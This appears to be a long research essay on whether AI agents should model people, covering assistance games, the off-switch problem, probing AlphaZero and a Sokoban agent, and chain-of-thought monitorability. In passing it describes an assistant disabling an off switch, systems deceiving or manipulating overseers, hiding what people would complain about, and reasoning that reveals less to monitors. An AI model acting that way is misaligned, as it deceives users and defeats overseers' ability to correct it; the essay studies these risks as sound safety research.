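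An agent could learn much more from these traces about people's bodies, schedules and purposes than about what any individual believes. It couldn't work out from the height of a bench how an engineer would react to a lie. It could learn far more from software, because people write the error messages, file names and comments in programs. Silver and Sutton's agents could hardly avoid this text, because they would operate computers through the same interfaces as people.

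An agent could quickly fill the remaining gaps in its knowledge of people by interacting with them. If it considers 1,000 types of operator equally likely, ten well-chosen yes-or-no observations could be enough to identify the right one. An agent trained from scratch would learn more slowly, because it would first have to learn how operators differ. Its initial ignorance might protect the people it works with for weeks or months, but probably not for years.

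### The case for AI that understands people

Shah replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that avoiding human models would make AI systems much less useful. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possible behaviours a system has to choose from, so choosing one behaviour from a million takes about 20 bits, and a real system has vastly more than a million options. A general preference for plans with little impact supplies only a few bits. The most useful system would correctly interpret the most information about what people want, so it would understand people very well.

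Designers can supply some of this information without giving the system a human model. DeepMind's cooling controller, for example, received people's wishes as 83 numerical limits. But Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that people who try to write out a task in full often leave out things they care about. This is one reason researchers want systems that can work out what people mean. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that copying parts of human thinking may be the best approach to some tasks.

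If systems without human models are less useful, some developers will build systems with them. Shah saw only two ways to prevent this. Governments and companies could coordinate very strongly, or one developer could get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. That developer's AI would have to help change the world without predicting how society would respond. People would have to plan for that response themselves, using whatever technology the AI had invented, and Shah thought this would be particularly difficult.

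Shah also thought that human oversight was more valuable than keeping a system ignorant of people, even though feedback on its reasoning gives it information about its overseers. He accepted that a science system without human models might be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people, because it would have to predict its overseers to betray them successfully. But a much more capable system might seek more resources, learn about the outside world to get them, and soon understand people well enough to deceive them. It would then have a human model without having learned, through oversight, to help people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever.

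### Assistance games

Work on *assistance games* treats a model of the person as the source of safety. In the version studied by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a person has a preference $\theta$ that the assistant can't observe. The person takes an action $a_H$, the assistant sees it and responds with an action $a_A$, and both receive the same reward:

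$$r(a_H, a_A; \theta)$$

Suppose an office worker wants quiet on half of all days and company on the rest. Each morning the worker closes the door or leaves it open, and the assistant either holds phone calls or puts them through. Both get 1 point if the assistant does what the worker wants and 0 otherwise, but closing the door lowers both scores by 0.1 because the room gets stuffy. An assistant that ignores the door averages at most 0.5. If the worker closes the door only when wanting quiet, and the assistant learns what a closed door means, they average 0.95. The assistant has no separate goal that it could pursue by exploiting the worker, and it scores higher when it understands the worker better.

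Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an optimal assistant would avoid misalignment with human values. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would earn. The total shortfall from that level over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring other factors, the shortfall averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. For the office worker, the guarantee is only about 0.6, not much better than ignoring the door, though the assistant might do better in practice.

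The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular algorithm too, and the assistant to receive the true reward after every round. It also assumes that the person's preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn without this last assumption. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what the person wants, which is one of the main dangers of a system that models people well.

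An assistant is harder to judge when it knows things the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out that earlier theory about whether an AI system would let people switch it off assumed that people know everything the system knows. Suppose an assistant running a chemical plant can tell that a strange noise is harmless, but the operator can't and reaches for the off switch, which would ruin the batch. If there is no time to explain, an assistant that shares the operator's goals might do best by disabling the switch. To the operator, an assistant with bad goals would look exactly the same. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines how even an assistant that shares a person's goals might withhold information for the person's benefit, which could make it hard to tell from a manipulative one.

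Silver and Sutton value agents that understand people partly because the world changes after designers finish their work. Suppose an AI that schedules buses is rewarded for every passenger they carry, and a pandemic begins. A fixed system would keep filling the buses, whereas an agent that recognised the passengers' alarm could reduce the crowding. But, as Byrnes argues, recognising distress doesn't give an agent a reason to prevent it. An agent rewarded for the absence of complaints might also learn to hide whatever people would complain about. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, so they must be very trustworthy.

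### Where Garrabrant and Shah disagree

Neither Garrabrant nor Shah expects avoiding human models to work, but Shah favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. They disagree about whether researchers should spend much effort on making systems safe by keeping them ignorant of people.

Garrabrant and Shah disagree partly because they have different expectations of oversight. If Garrabrant is right that overseers can't tell helpful modelling from manipulation, good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of safety, and a system that doesn't model people at all would be worth a large loss of usefulness. If Shah's optimism about oversight is justified, banning human models would sacrifice both usefulness and good supervision.

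They also differ somewhat on what science alone could achieve. Garrabrant's case requires that developers can build a general system for science without models of humans, that this system would be safer, and that its discoveries would be enough to protect the world from other AI. If each claim independently had a 30% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 3%. Garrabrant thought the combination likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

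Shah was a little more pessimistic about each part. He cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as proof that AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people. But he would bet against AI doing general scientific reasoning this way, because a system that didn't learn to reason from humans would have to develop that ability through something like evolution. Garrabrant added that this could be dangerous in itself, since people might not understand the reasoning that emerged. As for protecting the world, he suggested that a science system might invent brain-scanning technology, which would let researchers run accurate copies of people instead of training AI to imitate them. Neither had a detailed account of how this would work.

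Shah guessed that an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Even if he is right, some additional researchers might do more good working on the neglected approach. Suppose ten more people could raise its chance of success from 0.5% to 1%, or raise the chance for oversight from 60% to 60.2%. The first would do more good, as long as the approaches don't interfere with each other. Garrabrant similarly wanted people to investigate approaches that might fail for different reasons, because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

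Learning from real-world experience makes it harder to keep an AI from knowing much about people. Kumar and Garrabrant recommend deciding early whether a system should model people, because they think it should do so either very well or not at all. If designers decide against human models but the agent keeps learning after its release, they can enforce that decision only by controlling what the agent observes for as long as it runs.

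## Whether human models learned from experience are harder to read than those learned from text

Whether designers want an agent to know little about people or to understand people without manipulating them, they have to check what it has learned. This depends on *legibility*, meaning how easily people can find, read and check what a system has represented internally. If human models learned from experience are less legible than those learned from text, agents like the ones Silver and Sutton propose could be harder to supervise than chatbots, even if they knew no more about people.

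### Locating, recognising and stating

Suppose a factory agent calls the supervisor instead of alerting the operator, because the operator no longer trusts alerts after too many false alarms. The agent's model of the operator could be readable in several senses.

Researchers may be able to locate the agent's model of its operator. They would need to find activations that differ depending on whether the operator is trusting or suspicious, and show that changing those activations changes whom the agent calls.

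They may also *recognise* what they have found if it matches a concept people already have, such as trust. The agent may also *state* its reasoning, for example by writing that the operator has stopped believing the alarm.

A model can be easy to read in one sense and not in another. Researchers might find a variable that controls the agent's choice without knowing what it stands for. A chatbot might give a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how it decided. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user.

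### A structure without labels

Silver and Sutton admit that agents that learn from experience may be harder to interpret. The strongest reason to expect this is that experience doesn't come with words.

People who write about a suspicious operator tend to use words like "suspicious", and a model that predicts their text has to learn when those words fit. Researchers can use the same words to search the network. They could have another language model write 1,000 short scenes, half of them with a suspicious operator, and train a probe on them the same afternoon.

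An agent trained from scratch learns only from its sensor readings, actions and rewards. Byrnes describes a world model learned this way as a large structure without labels. One activation might rise after each false alarm and fall after a repair, but nothing connects it with the word "trust". To train a probe for suspicion, researchers need moments when they know whether the operator was suspicious. If they question the operator after each of 20 daily alerts, collecting 1,000 examples will take 50 days. The questions might also make the operator more suspicious.

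Part of the advantage of text is that researchers already know what the words mean. Text doesn't necessarily make the inside of a network any tidier. If someone replaced each word in the training text with its own arbitrary number, a network trained on the numbers could learn just as well, but researchers without the list matching numbers to words would find it much harder to read.

Text also contains distinctions that writers thought worth making, and training on reward may not preserve them. Suppose the factory agent has learned to add 0.3 for each recent false alarm and 0.1 for each hour since the operator's last break, and to call the supervisor when the total reaches 1. Three false alarms and one hour give the same total as one false alarm and seven hours. This score could predict unanswered alerts very well, but it combines distrust with tiredness. A probe for trust would be partly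 right, so researchers might mistake the combined score for trust.

Human models learned from text can also be hard to read. A language model reading a novel may represent what each character believes, what the narrator knows and what the author wants the reader to think. A probe for suspicion could respond to any of these, or just to the word "suspicion". An agent that has met only one operator avoids this confusion because it has only one person to model, and its whole model of that operator might be a few numbers. Crude models are easier to read because they contain less, so a fair comparison requires models that predict people equally well.

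### Do different learners converge?

An operator who distrusts an alarm behaves the same way whether an agent reads about the behavior or watches it. If training on text and training on experience both require good predictions of the same people, they might produce similar representations.

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version of this idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. As Nayebi summarises it, general learning pressures drive AI systems towards a shared statistical model of reality. If that's true, researchers might be able to find a concept in a language model, where it is easy to label, and then look for its match in an agent trained from scratch.

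Nayebi proves a related result about the memories of two agents that face the same tests and whose average regret falls towards zero. Suppose each agent's memory distinguishes between two histories only if some test requires clearly different bets for them, and the evaluation includes tests that expose every such difference. Then both memories must divide histories into the same groups, so each can be translated into the other without losing anything.

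The translation rule doesn't have to be simple. Suppose the operator may be trusting or suspicious, and at the desk or away, and the agent needs to tell all four cases apart. One agent could store trust and presence separately. Another could store presence, along with a variable that is 1 only if the operator is trusting and away or suspicious and at the desk:

| Operator | First agent: trusting?, at desk? | Second agent: mixed variable, at desk? |
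|---|---|---|
| Trusting, at desk | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Trusting, away | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Suspicious, at desk | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Suspicious, away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both memories contain the same information. A linear probe can read trust perfectly from the first, but it can be right in at most three of the four cases on the second. Under the theorem, these two agents would count as having converged, even though researchers who use linear probes can read one much more easily than the other.

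The assumption about unnecessary distinctions also makes it hard to use the theorem to compare a language model with an agent trained from scratch. A language model that has read about thousands of factories surely retains distinctions that make no difference to one operator's alerts. The two systems have also trained on very different tests. The theorem therefore supports the hope of convergence only for agents that have the same job and keep no unnecessary distinctions in memory.

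Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying an agent's choices, since Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent's choices reveal its world model. This could show how likely the agent thinks the operator is to answer, but not whether the agent represents the reason.

### Evidence from systems trained on text

Researchers have located several simple human models in networks trained on text, such as a neuron that tracks the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes to read attributes of a user from a chatbot's activations. A chatbot can pick up such attributes from a conversation without mentioning them, so a probe may reveal a model of the user that the chatbot's answers don't.

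These successes partly reflect how easy it is to get labelled examples. Researchers can write conversations for users of any age or profession and know the right label for each. They also choose attributes that already have names. A chatbot trained on user feedback might well group its users in some way that nobody has thought of, and a probe for age can't reveal that.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

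McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, consider whether networks learn human-recognisable concepts only because they train on human data. AlphaZero is a good test case because it was trained without any human games.

The researchers needed a way to label chess positions. They took concepts from Stockfish, a chess engine whose evaluation people had written by hand, and added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has two bishops. A program could calculate each concept's value for any position. The researchers then trained sparse linear probes, which can use only a small part of the network's activations, on positions from human games. They measured how well each probe predicted its concept with

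$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat c)^2}{\sum (c-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the concept's true value, $\hat c$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position from AlphaZero's activations with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards after 64,000 training steps, but with a very low $r^2$ early in training. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the board position AlphaZero received as input, so the network was computing something relevant to those concepts. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, which fits the idea that agents with the same task converge.

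The result closest to a model of another agent is that a probe could detect whether AlphaZero's opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network considers its opponent's possible moves and their consequences, as well as its own. This is a model of what an opponent could do, but it doesn't include what the opponent believes or is likely to overlook.

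Some concepts were much harder to find in AlphaZero. Probes for several pawn concepts did badly at every layer, perhaps because each probe could use too few activations to track pawns well. Accuracy for threats peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed the concept. Later layers either discarded that information or encoded it in a more complex way.

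A probe's errors can also be informative. Among the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off, 12 predictions favoured White too much. In all 12 positions, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish doesn't need to include this in its score because its search will play out the exchange. The errors might have looked like noise, but they revealed a systematic difference between the two programs.

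McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes reveal only correlations, so AlphaZero might use something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. Still, the study is good evidence that a network can learn concepts people recognise without human data. It is weaker evidence about human models. Chess players have spent centuries naming the game's important features, and a program can label a million positions with them automatically, but no program can calculate from a camera image whether an operator trusts an alarm.

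### Concepts that people didn't have

A probe can detect only what researchers think to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players didn't already have.

They used the lines of play that AlphaZero considers before it moves. For each position, they compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for a direction $v$ in the activations that separated them:

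$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ are those at the same step of a rejected line. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours a direction that uses few activations. The resulting direction may represent whatever made AlphaZero prefer the line, and researchers don't have to name it in advance.

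Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidate concepts passed both of the researchers' tests. The first tested whether a less trained version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in positions involving a concept, could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested whether AlphaZero's games expressed the concept better than human games did, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

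Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested they understood its plans. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the attack is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

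So people can learn to recognise at least some concepts that a system discovered from experience. But the students were among the best chess players in the world, and the researchers relied on their ability to generalise from examples without a verbal explanation. Finding AlphaZero's move also doesn't prove that a player uses the same concept as the network.

The same method could help researchers read human models. They could compare the message a health assistant chose with those it rejected, look for a direction that separates them, and then show psychologists the situations where that direction was strongest.

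A few good concepts can help a chess coach, but someone checking an agent for manipulation needs to find all the important ones. Many of the discarded candidates were already known or applied to a single position, so the 97.6% figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero is beyond human understanding. Still, a supervisor using a method that discards so much would be unsure what was in the discarded part.

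### Plans in a box-pushing agent

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess and a search procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that was given neither. It learned by RL to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps.

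The researchers guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They trained probes to predict both from the 32 activations at that square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to compute much by itself, and it did far better than a probe given the puzzle instead of the activations.

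Together, the probes' predictions formed a map of the agent's plan. The researchers could watch the agent extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and abandon blocked routes. When they made it wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

The researchers then changed the agent's plans by editing its activations. In puzzles designed so that the agent would normally take the shorter of two routes, they added the probe's direction for "never step here" along the short route, and the direction for the long route's first step at the start of that route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of tests. When they tried to redirect a box instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of the route tests and 4% to 32% of the box tests.

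This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the agent followed the altered plan. It also shows that researchers can locate and recognise something an agent learned only from experience, even when its designers gave it no separate model of the environment. But Sokoban makes this unusually easy, because the agent's activations are arranged in the same grid as the puzzle, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They would have no such guide to where an agent represents a person's intentions.

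To label their examples, Bush and colleagues only had to let the agent finish each puzzle and record where it went. Researchers could label examples for a response model in the same way, by automatically recording whether the operator answered each alert. This doesn't work for a mental-state model, because an operator's actions rarely reveal exactly what the operator believed. The lack of labels may therefore make mental-state models learned from experience hard to read, without affecting response models much.

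Neither chess nor Sokoban training involved people. The Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues are more relevant, since probes could read a partner's speed from the agents' memory, but the partners were programs and speed is easy to observe. None of these studies compares a human model learned from experience with one learned from text, so they don't show which is easier to read. They do make it hard to defend the most pessimistic view, that whatever an agent learns from experience will be alien to people.

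### Written reasoning after RL

Most agents that learn from experience today begin as language models, and many write out their reasoning before they act. Supervisors can read this *chain of thought*, which an agent trained from scratch lacks. If the health assistant writes that the user is lonely and will answer more messages if praised, a supervisor can see both its model of the user and what it is using that model for.

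OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading this reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. To be useful, the reasoning must be informative as well as readable. If an assistant plans to flatter a lonely user but writes only "I should be supportive", the sentence is clear but omits the plan to flatter. Researchers call reasoning *monitorable* if it contains enough information for a reader to detect misbehaviour.

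RL could make reasoning harder to monitor because the reward usually depends on the final answer or action, not on whether people can follow the reasoning. The model writes in human language at first because it learned from human text, and it may keep doing so only as long as that helps. The more efficient ways of thinking that Silver and Sutton expect might use symbols or continuous quantities instead of words.

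Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that this kind of legibility may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose it. Developers may train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally let the reasoning affect its grade. The model may reason in its activations instead of in text. Even grading only the answer can change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

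That paper adds badly specified rewards to the list. These are a particular concern for agents that learn from experience, because rewards such as a health assistant's heart rate and sleep measurements only approximate what the user wants.

But RL doesn't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better monitorability as a by-product of RL on problems with checkable answers. This is plausible for a long calculation, where writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. It may be less true of judgements about people, because a model could recognise that a user is gullible as quickly as it recognises that a review is negative, without needing to write out any steps.

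Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three types of test for measuring how informative reasoning is. Researchers could adapt one type, which relies on interventions, to human models. They might add a detail suggesting that a user is gullible, see whether the advice changes, and if it does, check whether the reasoning mentions the detail.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post predicts that monitoring will become harder still. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models may also reveal less if they can control what they write, even if nobody trained them to evade a monitor.

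This trend could have causes other than RL. According to OpenAI, researchers worry that changes in data sources, or simply continued scaling, could make reasoning less monitorable.

A system first trained on text can state its reasoning in language, but a more capable model may not need to write as much of it down. A language model that can predict a user's reaction without writing anything is no easier to monitor through its written reasoning than an agent trained from scratch. It might still be easier to probe, because researchers can write labelled examples for it.

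### A direct comparison

Researchers could test whether experience itself makes human models harder to read by building a simulated workshop where an agent fetches tools for operators. The operators would be programs with hidden states, such as where each believes a tool is, which job it prefers and how long it will wait. The researchers would know these states exactly, so they could label as many examples as they needed.

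They would then train three agents with the same type and size of network:

| Agent | Training |
|---|---|
| Experience | RL in the workshop, from scratch |
| Full text | Written accounts of workshop episodes, including what the operators thought, then just enough RL to act |
| Behaviour-only text | The same accounts without any words for beliefs, wishes or intentions, then the same RL |

The researchers would compare the agents at a point when the agents predict the operators equally well, because otherwise a difference between the probes might only mean that one agent knew more. They would also repeat each training run several times, since two networks trained in the same way can differ.

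Researchers could measure how easy a belief is to locate by counting the labelled examples a probe needs to reach 90% accuracy. If the full-text agent needed 100 and the experience agent needed 10,000, the experience agent's model would be much harder to find. If the behaviour-only agent also needed about 10,000, the full-text agent's advantage would probably come from words for mental states rather than from text in general.

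A failed probe wouldn't show that an agent's model of beliefs was hard to read, because the agent might have no such model. Each agent would therefore also need a behavioural test that it couldn't pass just by watching the operators. In a version of the goggles test, the agent would first try two coloured screens for itself. Someone would then move a tool while an operator stood behind one of the screens, and the agent would have to predict where the operator would look for the tool.

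| Passes the behavioural test? | Can a probe read the belief? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A legible mental-state model |
| Yes | No | A mental-state model that is hard to read |
| No | Yes | Traces of the belief that the agent doesn't use |
| No | No | No mental-state model |

The test is hard, so all the agents might fail it. The researchers could then still compare response models, such as those of how long each operator will wait. If a probe succeeded, they would change the belief it had found and check whether the agent brought the tool to a different place.

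Testing whether people can recognize the agents' concepts requires human judges. The researchers could use a method like Schut and colleagues' to extract directions from each network without naming them first. For each direction, judges would study 20 situations where it was strong, without knowing which agent it came from. They would describe what the situations had in common and predict whether the direction would be strong in new ones. If the judges did equally well with all three agents, experience would not have produced stranger concepts.

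Testing statements would be harder because the experience agent has no language. The researchers could use the same 500 examples to teach all three agents to report an operator's belief by choosing among a few symbols, then ask for reports in unfamiliar situations. This would test how easily a person could teach each agent to describe its model. However, an agent might learn to report correctly without using the same information when it acts.

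A cheaper experiment would cover the agents that companies are building. Researchers could train a linear probe to read users' beliefs from a language model's activations, continue training the model with RL, and apply the same probe at regular intervals. If its accuracy fell, they would train a new probe. If the new probe worked, the model would still represent users' beliefs, but in a different form. If it failed, the model might have lost the information or encoded it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

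The workshop experiment favours legibility in one respect, because its researchers would write the operators' hidden states as beliefs and preferences. Learning those concepts would therefore help an agent predict the operators. Real people may be easier to predict using variables that nobody has named. A follow-up with real operators could test this, but the researchers would again have to stage scenes to know what the operators believed.
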